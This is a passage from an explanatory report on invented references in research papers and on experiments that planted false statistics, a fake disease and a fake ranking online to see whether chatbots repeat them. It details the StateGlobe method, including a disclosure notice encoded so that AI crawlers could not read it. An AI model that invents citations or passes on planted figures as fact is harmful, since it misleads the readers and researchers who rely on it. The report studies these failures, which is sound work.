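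Chatbots look better in a newer test, described in *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026). The American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard wrote questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. Popular chatbots mostly debunked the stories, though the AI summaries above search results did worse. A chatbot with web access can often find an existing rebuttal to a well-known false story, but there is none for a percentage that a model has just made up.

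## Counts of invented references in the scientific literature

Scholarly papers are much easier to search for invented references than newspapers or government reports, because nearly all papers end with a reference list in a fairly standard form. In 2026 two teams each checked the reference lists of about 2.5 million papers against public databases of published research. Both found that invented references had multiplied since 2023, but one team's estimate for biomedical journals is more than twenty times the other's.

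### An excess over the level before ChatGPT

*LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 111 million references in papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from four collections. arXiv (mostly physics, mathematics and computer science), bioRxiv (biology) and SSRN (social sciences and law) hold preprints, which researchers post before or instead of publishing in a journal. The fourth, PubMed Central, is a US government archive of biomedical journal articles, from which the team took a random 10%.

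They left out references that give no title, 18.2% of the total, and looked up every other title in the combined records of two large databases, Semantic Scholar and OpenAlex. In their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, they list three ways for a title to match:

- it differs from a title in the database by at most three single-character edits
- one of the two titles begins or ends with the other, as happens when an author omits a subtitle
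- the characters that must be inserted or deleted to turn one title into the other come to at most 10% of their combined length

The first search found 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest were not invented, because some cited news articles or government reports, and in others the software had extracted the journal's name instead of the title. Zhao and colleagues used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to remove the non-academic references, which left 2.33% unmatched. They then used the model to extract the titles again, and a second search reduced the unmatched share to 1.54%.

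The last check was Google Scholar, which covers more than the other databases. If it listed the paper itself, the reference passed. If it listed the title only because other papers cited it, Zhao and colleagues required at least three mentions. Google Scholar creates entries for titles it finds only in reference lists, so an invented reference can generate its own record.

Some references failed all these checks even before ChatGPT existed, for example because no database covered the journal. Zhao and colleagues therefore did not treat each failure as an invention. They measured how far the share of unmatched references had risen since November 2022, the month of ChatGPT's release, with this regression:

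U = α + ε(t) + γ(v) + error

U is 1 if a reference is unmatched and 0 if it is matched, and α is the starting level. The term γ(v) adjusts for the journal or other venue cited, since references to some venues are always harder to find. The estimate of interest is ε(t), the rise since November 2022 in the chance that a reference from month t is unmatched. If 0.2% of references went unmatched in November 2022 and 0.5% did in a later month, with the same mix of venues, the excess is 0.3%, or three references in every thousand, though the method cannot identify which three.

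| Collection | Papers | References | Excess in August 2025 | Estimated invented references that month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| arXiv | 1,465,145 | 44.1 million | 0.39% | 3,353 |
| bioRxiv | 261,928 | 21.2 million | 0.21% | 478 |
| SSRN | 421,698 | 26.8 million | 1.91% | 767 |
| PubMed Central (10% sample) | 374,807 | 19.2 million | 0.27% | 8,140 |

The team calculated the monthly numbers by multiplying the excess by the number of references. They then fitted an exponential curve to project the last months of 2025, which gave 146,932 invented references for the year. Because this total is an estimate and partly a forecast, "about 150,000" would describe it better. PubMed Central supplies almost two thirds of the August total. The sample averages only about 270,000 references a month, and 0.27% of those is roughly 700, so the team must have multiplied by about ten to represent the whole archive.

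The method also predicts what share of the unmatched references are invented. In the example above, it is 0.3 out of 0.5, or 60%. Eight students tested such predictions by searching the web, without using language models, for 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections. For every collection, the predicted share was within the margin of error of the share they found to be invented. That margin is about ten percentage points for a sample of 100, so the test is coarse, but it would have shown if the excess were mostly real papers.

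The steepest rise began in mid-2024, about 18 months after ChatGPT's release. Zhao and colleagues suggest that people first used chatbots to polish prose and only later used AI search tools and research assistants that supply citations. Slow journal publication cannot fully explain the delay, because arXiv preprints, which don't wait for journals, show the same pattern. The researchers also ran 127,182 arXiv abstracts through software that detects AI-written text. Subfields with more signs of AI writing tended to have more invented references, with a correlation of 0.441. The correlation is moderate evidence that language models caused the rise, and the timing is probably stronger evidence.

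### Many papers with a few inventions each

Zhao and colleagues found that the excess came from more than a small number of careless or dishonest authors. In PubMed Central, the share of papers in which up to a tenth of the references were unmatched grew by 1.43 percentage points, while the share in which at least half were unmatched grew by 0.018 points. The corresponding increases on SSRN were larger, at 7.4 and 2.0 points. A paper with 20 invented references counts only once in these figures, so the worst papers may still account for a large part of all invented references.

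Researchers who cited nonexistent work tended to be less experienced. On arXiv, the last authors on their papers, often the most senior members of a team, had 62.1% fewer earlier publications than last authors on comparable papers. In PubMed Central the difference was 27.4%. The invented references, by contrast, tended to name well-known researchers. Where the study team could link a supposed author to a real researcher, that researcher had published 68.8% more than those named in comparable real references. The MAHA report's false citations of working specialists fit this pattern.

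Rates were clearly lower in the top tenth of journals by impact and clearly higher in the bottom tenth. Among the journals in between, rates ranged from 0.11% to 0.24% with no clear trend.

Zhao and colleagues also obtained 30,981 submissions that arXiv's moderators had rejected. By August 2025, the rate of invented references in rejected submissions had reached 2.2%, several times the rate in accepted ones. An estimated 78.8% of all invented references submitted to arXiv still got past moderation. Moderators usually start from the title and abstract and do not check reference lists, so the estimate reflects the effect of general screening, not how well a deliberate check would work.

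To test whether journals catch invented references, the team compared 2,241 bioRxiv preprints that had unmatched references with their published versions. An estimated 85.3% of the invented references remained after publication. This figure overstates how often journals miss invented references, because the sample includes only preprints that a journal accepted. It leaves out any manuscript that an editor rejected over its false references.

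Some editors reject manuscripts with invented references. *The growing problem of hallucinated citations* (Naddaf and Quill, 2026), a feature in *Nature*, reports that a co-lead editor of one political science journal turned down a quarter of about 100 submissions in one month for this reason. The head of Grounded AI, a company that sells citation checks to publishers, told Naddaf and Quill that its tool flags roughly ten times as many problems in submissions as in published papers. Journals therefore seem to remove invented references mostly by rejecting papers rather than by correcting the ones they accept.

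### Individually identified references in biomedicine

The other large study began after a journal queried a reference in a paper by Maxim Topaz, who develops AI for health care at Columbia University. Topaz had used an AI tool to polish the paper, and the tool had inserted a source that did not exist, according to Bove (2026), in *AI hallucinations are infiltrating expert work*. He told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that he had checked the citations himself and missed the invented one.

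Topaz and four colleagues published their audit in *The Lancet* in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) notes that it is a letter, which is shorter than a full research article. Some news reports say the team examined 97 million references, and others say 125.6 million. Practical Neurology's *Investigators Find Rising Rate of Fabricated Citations in Biomedical Literature* (2026) explains both numbers. The team extracted 125,615,773 references from 2,471,758 papers in PubMed Central, published between January 2023 and 18 February 2026. It checked only the 97.1 million, about 77%, that carried a PubMed identifier, the number that the US National Library of Medicine gives to each article in its index.

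CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* (2026) describes a program that retrieved the record for each reference's identifier and compared it with the reference printed in the citing paper. Filters removed mismatches with harmless causes, such as abbreviated titles. The program then searched for the remaining titles in PubMed, Crossref, OpenAlex and Google Scholar. The team recorded a reference error if the program found the title under another identifier, and classified the reference as fabricated if it found the title nowhere.

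Researchers found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 papers. In 2023, one paper in 2,828 contained at least one. The share had grown to one in 458 by 2025 and to one in 277 in early 2026 (up to 18 February). The number of fabricated references per 10,000 papers rose from about 4 in 2023 to 56.9 in early 2026.

As in the study by Zhao and colleagues, most affected papers had few invented references. Three or more appeared in 246 papers, which leaves 2,564, or 91%, with one or two. CIDRAP miscopied this as "91% of 2,564 papers", when 2,564 is itself the 91%.

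The worst paper that the team describes concerned a urological operation. Of the 30 references checked, 18 did not exist, though they all suited the topic and named real urologists. The team also found 11 papers in one surgical journal that shared two authors and contained 15 fabricated references on subjects as distant as gene editing and gut bacteria. The team suspects a paper mill, a business that sells manuscripts. It could not establish who or what made up any given reference, so language models may not have produced all 4,046 fabricated references.

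The rate was 57% higher in review articles than in other papers. Topaz told 林 that a false entry is harder to notice in a review's long reference list, and that review authors are especially likely to use AI to summarise a large literature. In Columbia Nursing's *Nearly 3,000 peer-reviewed medical papers have fake citations* (2026), he said some of the fabricated references have already spread to other papers and to systematic reviews, which doctors rely on for treatment guidelines. At the time of the audit, publishers had taken no action on 98.4% of the affected papers, all but about 45.

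Reviewers who checked the system's results by hand put its precision at 91%. If that rate holds for all 4,046 references, about 360 of them are real. The team did not measure how many invented references the system missed.

### Why the estimates for PubMed Central differ

Both studies found about 51 references per paper in PubMed Central, which allows a rough comparison. With the excess that Zhao and colleagues estimated for August 2025, the calculation is

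51 × 0.27% ≈ 0.14 invented references per paper

or about 1,400 per 10,000 papers. Topaz's team found 51.3 per 10,000 papers in the last quarter of 2025, about 27 times fewer. The calculation slightly exaggerates the gap, because the 0.27% applies only to academic references with a title. Leaving out a fifth of the references would still give a ratio above twenty. The totals are just as far apart. Zhao and colleagues estimate 8,140 invented references for a single month, twice what the audit found in more than three years.

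False alarms cannot explain the gap, because removing them would lower the audit's total and widen the gap. Assuming that the references the team skipped were invented as often as those they checked would close little of it, since that would only raise 51.3 to about 66.

The most likely explanation is that the skipped references were much worse. An article that does not exist has no PubMed identifier, so an invented reference could enter the audit only if it carried the identifier of a real article. This does happen. *谁的锅？* (李 and 梅, 2026) reports that in July 2026 *PNAS* retracted a commentary whose authors had asked Microsoft Copilot to turn PubMed identifiers into formatted references. Most of the dozen or so references could not be found in public databases. But a chatbot often gives only authors, a title, a journal and a year, and the audit skips such a reference unless somebody later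 adds an identifier.

The team skipped 28.5 million references, between 11 and 12 per paper. To close the gap, about 0.13 of those per paper, or 1.2%, would have to be invented. That rate is high but not absurd, and SSRN's was higher. Someone could test it by manually checking a few hundred randomly chosen references that lack identifiers.

The excess method can also overestimate the number of invented references. It counts any rise in unmatched references as invention, even if the cause is that authors cite more obscure journals or that databases take longer to list new articles. Zhao and colleagues reduced this risk by adjusting for venue and, in PubMed Central, by dropping venues that appeared fewer than ten times before 2023. If their estimate were still twenty times too high, the students would have found a real paper behind nearly every unmatched reference, but they did not.

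The higher estimate is therefore probably closer to the true total for PubMed Central. But editors cannot use it to tell whether a particular paper contains an invented reference, so they need a list like Topaz's to correct the record.

A third estimate falls between the other two. The journalists Naddaf and Quill worked with the company Grounded AI on a random sample of just over 4,000 publications from 2025, drawn equally from five large publishers. The company's software ranked the publications by risk, and the journalists checked the 100 most suspicious by hand. They confirmed at least one invalid reference in 65. In 22 the suspect references were genuine, and 13 remained unclear. If the same rate of 65 in 4,000 (1.6%) held for all of the roughly seven million scholarly publications of 2025, more than 110,000 would be affected. The true number may well be higher, because the sample does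 not represent small publishers and nobody checked a few hundred other publications that the software had rated somewhat risky.

### Smaller counts checked by hand

For *HalluCitation Matters*, Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026) collected all 17,842 papers from three leading language-technology conferences in 2024 and 2025, with 741,656 references in total. They concentrated on references that appeared to cite arXiv or the field's archive, where a real paper should be easy to find. A program picked out 4,104 titles with no close match. The researchers then searched for these by hand, moving on to the next paper once they had confirmed one invented reference.

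Sakai and colleagues found 295 papers with invented references, 20 from 2024 (0.28%) and 275 from 2025 (2.59%). At the last conference of 2025 the share was 3.7%. One paper cited a plausible but nonexistent article on AI for language learning, with a link to a real, unrelated paper. The people who wrote these papers work on language models professionally, so they probably knew that models can invent references. Sakai and colleagues point out that an author can also copy an invented reference from Google Scholar or a reference manager without using a chatbot.

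The smallest and most cautious count comes from *Testing Our Foundations*, which Denny, Barbre and colleagues wrote for a February 2027 conference. They studied 113,588 references from computing education papers published since 2021 and selected 464 suspicious ones. They classified a reference as invented only if repeated searches failed to find a valid publication and some detail was demonstrably false, such as a page range that does not exist. Thirty references in 14 papers qualified, all in papers from 2025 and 2026, which supports the view that this kind of error is new. At the field's main conference, the number of invented references rose from three in 2025 to 17 in 2026.

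Of the 30, 13 were entirely made up. The other 17 combined a real title with at least some false authors. Zhao and colleagues searched only for titles, so they would have accepted hybrids like these as real. They believe that hybrids are few compared with invented titles. These 30 references are a reason to doubt that, but a sample this small from one field cannot settle it, especially since half of the suspects came from a search for mismatched authors.

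The next table compares the share of papers with at least one invented reference in each count. Each share is likely to be too low, for a different reason.

| Count | Papers covered | Share affected | Main reason it may be too low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topaz's audit | Biomedical papers, 2025 | 0.22% | Skips references without a PubMed identifier |
| Naddaf and Quill | Five large publishers, 2025 | 1.6% | Hand check of only the 100 most suspicious publications |
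| Sakai and colleagues | Language-technology conferences, 2025 | 2.59% | Covers mainly references to arXiv and one archive |
| Denny and colleagues | Main computing education conference, 2026 | 2.3% | Requires a demonstrably false detail |

The fields differ too, so the table cannot show that one method is seven or ten times as sensitive as another. The trend is more consistent across the counts. In the Netherlands, the share of articles with nonexistent references has grown sevenfold since ChatGPT was released, according to Cursor's *Growing number of phantom citations in scientific articles* (2026).

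### What checking tools miss

Authors and editors can run similar checks with free software. In *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations*, Badalova and Mayr (2026) tested five tools on 104 references from three documents. They had already checked each reference by hand and found problems in 33, including wrong authors, faulty DOIs and untraceable works.

| Tool | Problem references found, of 33 | Good references wrongly flagged, of 71 |
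|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 32 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 31 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 29 | 28 |
| HalRef | 24 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 18 | 20 |

For four of the five tools, about half of the warnings were false. For HalRef, which is designed for papers in one conference's layout, more than two thirds were. The test set also had an unusually high share of bad references. If 27 references in 10,000 are invented, as Zhao and colleagues estimate for PubMed Central, a tool with RefChecker's results would find 26 of them and wrongly flag about 5,000 others. Three documents are too few to establish a tool's error rate, and easier documents might cause fewer false alarms. But even a tool that wrongly flagged 1% of good references would produce about 100 false alarms alongside the 27 invented references, and a person would still have to check each warning.

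Many real references look invented because of faults in the databases used to check them. When Denny and colleagues examined 828 references whose authors seemed not to match the record, the most common cause, in 229 cases, was an error in the publisher's data, although the printed paper listed the authors correctly. In one record, a Spanish "ñ" had split a surname in two. References to old or foreign-language journals can also look invented because the databases cover those journals poorly.

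Tools can also accept a reference they should reject. Those that check only the title will pass a real title with false authors. An invented title can also become harder to detect as more people cite it, and an index can contribute to this citation laundering without any author intending it. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication but that already appeared in other papers' reference lists. Their own rule would accept such a title after three mentions.

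A title search also misses real papers cited for something they do not contain, like the sources to which PwC misattributed figures. Zhao and colleagues consider this kind of error more common than invented titles, and say that reliable ways to detect it are still under development.

### No count of invented numbers

For all these counts, the programs looked up the titles, authors and identifiers of references but did not evaluate the sentences that cited them. An invented percentage would pass every check described here if it had a real reference or none at all.

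Researchers also cannot use these counts to estimate how many statistics are invented. Some invented references are cited for a percentage, others for a definition or a general remark, and a number cited to an invented reference may still be correct, as in the MAHA report. Zhao and colleagues, Sakai and colleagues, and Denny and colleagues worked from reference lists and did not record what claim each invented reference was cited to support.

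Checking whether a source supports a claim takes longer than checking whether the source exists, and the examples are small or old. Denny and colleagues mention a 2021 study by Simon, Luxton-Reilly and Adelakun-Adeyemo, which found that computing educators who cited research on pass rates did not always represent its conclusions accurately. That study predates ChatGPT, so language models are not necessarily the cause of misused statistics in recent papers. GPTZero compared only 33 of KPMG's citations with their nearest sources, and the researchers who investigated the claim about biodiversity in Indigenous territories traced a single number.

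Invented references and invented numbers are most closely connected in systematic reviews, which treat published studies as data. If a review reports that nine of twelve trials found a benefit, and two of the trials do not exist, both counts may be wrong. Naddaf and Quill cite the ethicists David Resnik and Mohammad Hosseini, who argue that an invented citation in such a review amounts to fabricated data.

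Someone could make a first estimate without new software by reading the sentences that cite Topaz's 4,046 references and counting how many contain a statistic. This would show how often an invented reference in biomedicine comes with a statistic, but not how many invented statistics come with a real reference or no reference.

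## Planted statistics and the route back into AI systems

A person who plants invented statistics online can track where they turn up because they know which numbers to look for. In March 2026, Metehan Yesilyurt, who studies how websites come to appear in AI answers, published a very large number of invented statistics on a site called StateGlobe. He reported that by October ChatGPT was opening the site's pages tens of thousands of times a month, and that a financial group, an academic paper and a business publication had cited its figures.

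### How Yesilyurt built StateGlobe

Yesilyurt (2026) explains in *I Built a 60,000-Page AI Website for $10* that he modelled his website, StateGlobe, on Statista, a well-known statistics portal. He paired 300 topics in digital marketing and web technology with 200 countries and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-4.1 nano, write a page for each pair. One page covered how companies in Brazil divide their budgets for search engine optimisation (SEO), which aims to make a site rank higher in search results. Every page had five key statistics, three paragraphs of analysis and two questions with answers. The model produced all 300,000 statistics in under half an hour.

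The prompt asked for projections for 2026 based on industry trends, and nobody checked the output. The figures were all invented, even if some happened to be right. In *Mon expérience GEO s'est échappée du bac à sable* (2026), Yesilyurt wrote that every figure was deliberately false, but he cannot know that, because guesses based on trends are sometimes close to the truth and nobody has measured the true values for most of these topics.

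His accounts also disagree about the basic facts of the experiment. The table's October column combines his French article with a German summary of his results, *Erfundene Zahlen, und ChatGPT zitierte sie* (Cornelißen, 2026).

| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pages | 60,000 | About 50,000, plus 15,000 list articles added later |
| Model | GPT-4.1 nano | GPT-4.1 |
| Cost | About $10, or $20 with the domain name | About $50 |
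| Time taken | Under 30 minutes | A single day |

Some of these discrepancies may be harmless. "GPT-4.1" could be shorthand for the smaller version, and the higher cost could include the list articles. The number of pages is harder to reconcile, and the "50,000 false statistics" in the French article seems to be a number of pages, not statistics. The experiment is poorly documented, but this doesn't change whether other people cited the site.

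### What happened in seven months

In the French article, Yesilyurt wrote that his figures had appeared in an investment research note from Qatar's largest financial group, an academic article, an Indian business publication and a research report from a Canadian influencer community. More than 330 other websites linked to StateGlobe, including those of Shopify, DHL and the web host Bluehost. In the most recent 30 days, ChatGPT had opened its pages about 72,000 times.

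The last figure counts requests from ChatGPT-User, the program that fetches a page when ChatGPT looks something up in the middle of an answer. The 72,000 requests don't show how many answers contained an invented number, because ChatGPT can open several pages for one answer and use none of them. They were also spread over some 65,000 pages, which is about one request per page in a month. StateGlobe probably drew them because it covered so many subjects. It had a page for almost any pairing of marketing topic and country, including many on which no one had published a real figure, and a search for one of those would turn up few competing pages.

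Few of the people who received these answers seem to have opened the site. According to Cornelißen, Google Analytics attributed just over 10,000 visits to ChatGPT between March and October, or roughly 1,400 a month. That monthly average is about one visit for every 50 pages ChatGPT opened in the latest month.

Google indexed nearly every StateGlobe page within a week, but two updates to its ranking system soon cut the site's visibility, and individual pages now mostly appear in search results only 5 to 20 times. Cornelißen concludes that little of Google's long experience with mass-produced junk pages carries over to a chatbot's research. That may be right, but the Google figures count appearances in search results, while the ChatGPT figures count pages opened. Yesilyurt also had no comparison site with genuine statistics, so it isn't clear whether ChatGPT consulted StateGlobe more or less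 readily than it would a sound source on the same topics.

### The hidden notice

Yesilyurt put a box on StateGlobe's homepage explaining that AI had written everything as an experiment. He did not want OpenAI's crawler to read the box and discount the site, so he encoded the text. The page's source code held only an empty space and the encoded string, which a browser would decode and display but a crawler normally would not. To check, he requested the page under the crawler's name, and the response contained neither his name nor the word "experiment".

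The experiment therefore doesn't show whether ChatGPT would use statistics openly labelled as fake, but it is some evidence of how ChatGPT might treat an ordinary content farm, whose owner would not add a label. The notice only partly protected people, because it was on the homepage, and someone following a link from ChatGPT or a search engine would arrive at a single country's page. According to Cornelißen, the site was still online in October and carried a notice by then.

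### Trying to follow one figure

The most useful evidence would be a single percentage traced from the StateGlobe page to the sentence that cites it. Cornelißen notes that Yesilyurt did not identify the study or the financial group. The study is reportedly article 259 in volume 21, issue 8 of the *Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*. On the page *About Journal of Theoretical and Applied Electronic Commerce Research*, the publisher MDPI describes the journal as international, peer-reviewed and focused on digital commerce. StateGlobe's topics would fit well there. But without comparing the cited figure with the matching StateGlobe page, nobody can tell whether the paper's argument depends on an invented number or the paper only mentions one in passing.

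Even a complete match would not show how the author found the page. ChatGPT may have supplied it, but the author could also have found it through Google, which had indexed almost the whole site in its first week, or through a link from one of the 330 other domains. The tag "utm_source=chatgpt.com" in a reference, like the one GPTZero found in a PwC report, would be good evidence that the link came from the chatbot. Cornelißen writes that ChatGPT did the most to bring about the citations, but presents this as Yesilyurt's own analysis.

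Peec AI, Yesilyurt's employer, sells its services to companies that want to appear in AI answers, so a striking result is good publicity for it. His report on StateGlobe ends with advice on preparing statistics pages for language models. He also took most of the measurements himself, and only he can see the site's traffic logs. The link counts are easier to verify because they came from Ahrefs and Semrush, tools that anyone can pay to use. He studied only ChatGPT, so the results don't extend to Gemini, Perplexity or Google's AI summaries.

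### Citation laundering

Yesilyurt calls what happened to his numbers "citation laundering". Cornelißen quotes him as saying that "every citation made it look more trustworthy", though the data had not become any truer.

Few careful readers believe a percentage they find on an unknown website. But once ChatGPT has repeated it with a link and a user has copied it into a research note, readers see it under the name of a bank or a journal.

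How well supported a figure is depends on how many people measured it, not how many reports cite it. If ten reports give the same percentage and all ten took it from StateGlobe, there are still no measurements behind it. To find out how many people measured a figure, a reader has to trace every citation back to its original source. In StateGlobe's case, the source is certain because the person who planted the numbers has said so.

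Citation laundering also happens without anyone planting anything. *AI corrupts academic research with citations of nonexistent studies* (Çıtak, 2025) credits Andrew Heiss with finding that studies made up by language models later appear in professional scholarship. Similarly, Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of Google Scholar entries that they could not link to any real publication. Readers who try to open a made-up study will fail, though, unlike those who try to open StateGlobe's page on Brazil.

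### A made-up disease

Almira Osmanovic Thunström, a medical researcher at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, planted a made-up disease called "bixonimania", which supposedly came from looking at screens and caused sore, itchy eyes and pink eyelids. She had been teaching students how developers build language models and where the training text comes from. In Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*, she said that few of the students understood this, and few people in AI did either. She wanted a clear case she could trace through the whole system.

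Her team made the hoax easy to spot. According to Smithsonian magazine's *Scientists Invented a Disease to Test Whether A.I. Knew It Was Fake*, the lead author's name, Lazljiv Izgubljenovic, translates as "lying loser". The papers listed *The Lord of the Rings* and a "Galactic Triad" as funding sources and thanked colleagues on the Starship Enterprise. At least one contained the sentence "This entire paper is made up."

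Chatbots described the disease as real anyway. In April 2024, Microsoft's Copilot called it "an intriguing and relatively rare condition", Google's Gemini attributed it to too much exposure to blue light, and ChatGPT told users whether their symptoms might match it.

Osmanovic Thunström was surprised at how much weight the chatbots gave to preprints, which she called "academia's sort of tabloids". The dates suggest that the preprints mattered less at first than she thought. According to Genetic Literacy Project's *Bixonimania* (2026), the sequence began with two posts on the blogging site Medium on 15 March 2024, and the preprints followed on 26 April and 6 May. The chatbots' April replies came before the second preprint, and any from before 26 April came before both, so the two blog posts may have been enough to produce them.

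Some of the replies may not have drawn on any planted text. A chatbot asked "What is bixonimania?" can make up a definition from the question, which is a different fault from repeating something it found. Replies to users who asked only about discoloured eyelids and blue light are better evidence of repetition, because they still named the disease, and a model could hardly have come up with that word by itself.

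Some scientists also cited the preprints in their own papers. Smithsonian magazine takes this as a sign that those scientists had not read them, which seems very likely because the preprints mention the Starship Enterprise. The preprint server has since removed both papers, and bixonimania now has a Wikipedia page.

### A hot-dog ranking

In February 2026 the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published a single article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how many hot dogs they could eat. He put himself first and based the ranking on a South Dakota championship that does not exist. Within a day, ChatGPT and Google's AI tools were repeating the ranking to people who asked about it, though Anthropic's Claude did not.

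No other web page ranked journalists this way, so a chatbot that searched for such a ranking found Germain's article and nothing to contradict it. StateGlobe benefited from the same kind of gap tens of thousands of times. One page would have much less influence on the answer to a question that thousands of people have written about.

Companies do something similar when they publish rankings of the best products in their field and put their own first. In a study of 232,000 citations, Peec AI found that these self-promotional lists made up an average of 3.6% of ChatGPT's citations, compared with 10.3% for Google's AI Mode and 10.4% for Perplexity. Because ChatGPT cited such lists least, its heavy use of StateGlobe may not mean that its competitors would have used it less.

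The three experiments differ most in how much warning they gave.

| Experiment | What was planted | Warning | First known use by a chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| StateGlobe | About 300,000 marketing statistics | Notice on the homepage, invisible to crawlers | ChatGPT opened pages within 12 hours |
| Bixonimania | A disease, in two blog posts and two preprints | Jokes throughout, and an admission in the text | Under seven weeks |
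| Hot-dog ranking | One article | An absurd subject | Within a day |

Publicity partly corrected the false information about the disease and the ranking. A chatbot that searches for bixonimania today can find many articles about the hoax. Articles warning about StateGlobe name the website, but if a research note repeats one of its percentages without mentioning StateGlobe, a search for the number will not lead to the warning.

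### An encyclopedia written by a model

StateGlobe is small compared with Grokipedia, an online encyclopedia that Elon Musk's company xAI launched in October 2025. A language model writes Grokipedia's articles. Unlike on Wikipedia, people cannot edit the articles directly. They have to request changes, and the model handles those requests too.

*The Guardian* asked GPT-5.2, a ChatGPT model that has since been superseded, more than a dozen questions, and it cited Grokipedia nine times. The subjects included salaries in Iran's Basij paramilitary force, the ownership of an Iranian foundation and the life of the British historian Sir Richard Evans, according to Ammon News' *Latest ChatGPT model uses Elon Musk’s Grokipedia as source, tests reveal*. When the reporters directly asked ChatGPT to repeat misinformation about the January 2021 attack on the US Capitol, it did not cite Grokipedia.

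A chatbot may turn to such a source when better ones are scarce, which would explain the pattern. Basij salaries, for example, are hard to find and to check. The nine citations were not necessarily errors, because a model-written article can summarise real sources correctly. A dozen or so questions chosen by a newspaper also cannot show how often ChatGPT used the encyclopedia in general. The test does show that one company's model was citing an encyclopedia written by another company's model, even though nobody had planted the material as a test.

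### Retrieval and training are separate routes

A published falsehood can return to users through retrieval or through training. A model that learned a figure in training may repeat it without opening a page or citing a link. The falsehoods planted in experiments came back through retrieval. The hot-dog ranking appeared in answers within a day and bixonimania within weeks, too fast for training, since developers normally take months to produce a new model.

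The difference affects how a figure can be corrected. If Yesilyurt deletes a StateGlobe page, ChatGPT can no longer open it, although it may still find copies of the figure elsewhere. A developer who has already trained a model on the page has no comparable way to remove one fact from the model.

StateGlobe offers some evidence about the first stage of the training route. OpenAI's crawler GPTBot gathers text that the company may use to train models. It found the new site within minutes through the sitemap, a file that lists a site's pages for crawlers, although no other website linked to the site yet. Yesilyurt counted more than 29,000 GPTBot requests in the first 12 hours. In one three-hour period he logged 5,200 requests from GPTBot, 11 from Google's main crawler and one from ChatGPT-User.

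Other people can fake a crawler's name, so he later checked the IP addresses of supposed OpenAI crawlers against the company's published list. He does not make clear whether he checked the first 29,000 requests this way. If they were genuine, OpenAI collected at most about half of the site that day, and one of its own models had written the text it collected.

Developers discard a large part of what they crawl, including duplicates and pages that look mass-produced, and 60,000 pages built on one template are obvious candidates for removal. OpenAI has not disclosed what it did with them.

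Asking a later model for one of the figures would also be a poor way to find out whether it had learned that figure from StateGlobe. GPT-4.1 nano made up plausible numbers, and another OpenAI model may well make up similar ones. If both give 42% for the same question, the later model may have learned the figure or arrived at it independently. A planted number chosen at random would be easier to trace.

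### Errors that models have learned

The best-documented case of an error surviving in training data is the nonsensical phrase "vegetative electron microscopy". In 2025, researchers at Queensland University of Technology traced it to two articles from the 1950s. The software used to digitise them apparently read straight across two columns of print and joined "vegetative" in one to "electron microscopy" in the other. The phrase reappeared decades later in papers by Iranian scientists, probably through mistranslation, because the Persian words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

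The Australian team then had language models continue passages from the old articles. GPT-3 tended to complete them with the false phrase, while the older models GPT-2 and BERT did not. Later models, including GPT-4o, still produced it. The most likely source was Common Crawl, a huge public archive of web pages that many developers use for training.

The researchers could trace the phrase because it is so odd that hardly anyone would write it independently. A percentage is not distinctive in this way, as *GT-FENG* showed with Medicaid figures. Statistics could commonly persist in the same way, but nobody could show this from the number alone. *Officially corrected errors persist in AI training data* avoided this problem by choosing questions on which the old and the corrected text differ.

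### What training on model output implies

Research on "model collapse" often comes up in this context. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, trained a series of models, each on text written by the one before. The models gradually lost the rarer material in the original text, and their output became repetitive and nonsensical. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, found that this did not happen when they kept the original text and added the generated text to it. Their set-up is closer to the web, where old pages mostly remain when new ones appear.

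Neither experiment shows that a model will learn a particular false statistic from a particular page. Collapse is a decline in the whole range of what a model can write. A model that shows no sign of it may still have memorised a wrong figure for Brazil, or may have been trained on all of StateGlobe without retaining a single number. The link between collapse and invented figures is mainly indirect. If rare facts disappear first, a model may lose obscure but genuine statistics and have to guess them.

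For a single false fact, how often it appears probably matters more. The weak recall that makes models so bad at official statistics also protects them from most of StateGlobe's figures. Models will seldom memorise a figure that stays on its original page, but they are much more likely to memorise one that a bank, a journal and a few dozen marketing blogs have copied. Citation laundering would then work on models because it repeats the number in their training data, whereas readers believe the number because a respected institution printed it.

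### The ethics of planting falsehoods

Yesilyurt himself raises the main objection to his experiment, which is that the people whose questions ChatGPT answered with his pages had not agreed to take part. He had thought of the site as a sandbox, but its numbers spread beyond it.

There is still a reasonable case for planting falsehoods. Companies that run chatbots do not publish how often their products rely on worthless pages, and outsiders have few other ways to find out. Content farms were already publishing made-up statistics for profit, so one more site may have done little extra harm. A test that warned every user would also not measure ordinary behaviour.

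How strong the case is depends on the falsehood. Believing that a certain journalist can eat a great many hot dogs is unlikely to harm anyone. The bixonimania team chose a mild complaint and filled the papers with jokes, but a person with sore eyes who is told about the condition might still worry for nothing or, worse, put off seeing a doctor about a real one. Companies set budgets using figures like StateGlobe's, even though its subjects sound harmless, and a financial group's clients may have invested based on the group's research note.

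StateGlobe's scale and disclosure also count against it. Germain needed only one article to show that chatbots repeat planted claims. Yesilyurt published 60,000 pages and withheld the explanation from the programs most likely to spread the figures. He also left the site up, although by October he knew that institutions had cited the figures and that ChatGPT was opening the pages about 2,400 times a day. He could have replaced every page with a notice without losing any of the results he had already collected.

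His decision not to name the study or the financial group is harder to judge. It spares people public embarrassment for an ordinary mistake, but their readers have no way to learn that a number they rely on came from a half-hour run of GPT-4.1 nano. He could have written privately to the researchers and the financial group to ask for corrections.

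## Experiments on whether people notice invented information

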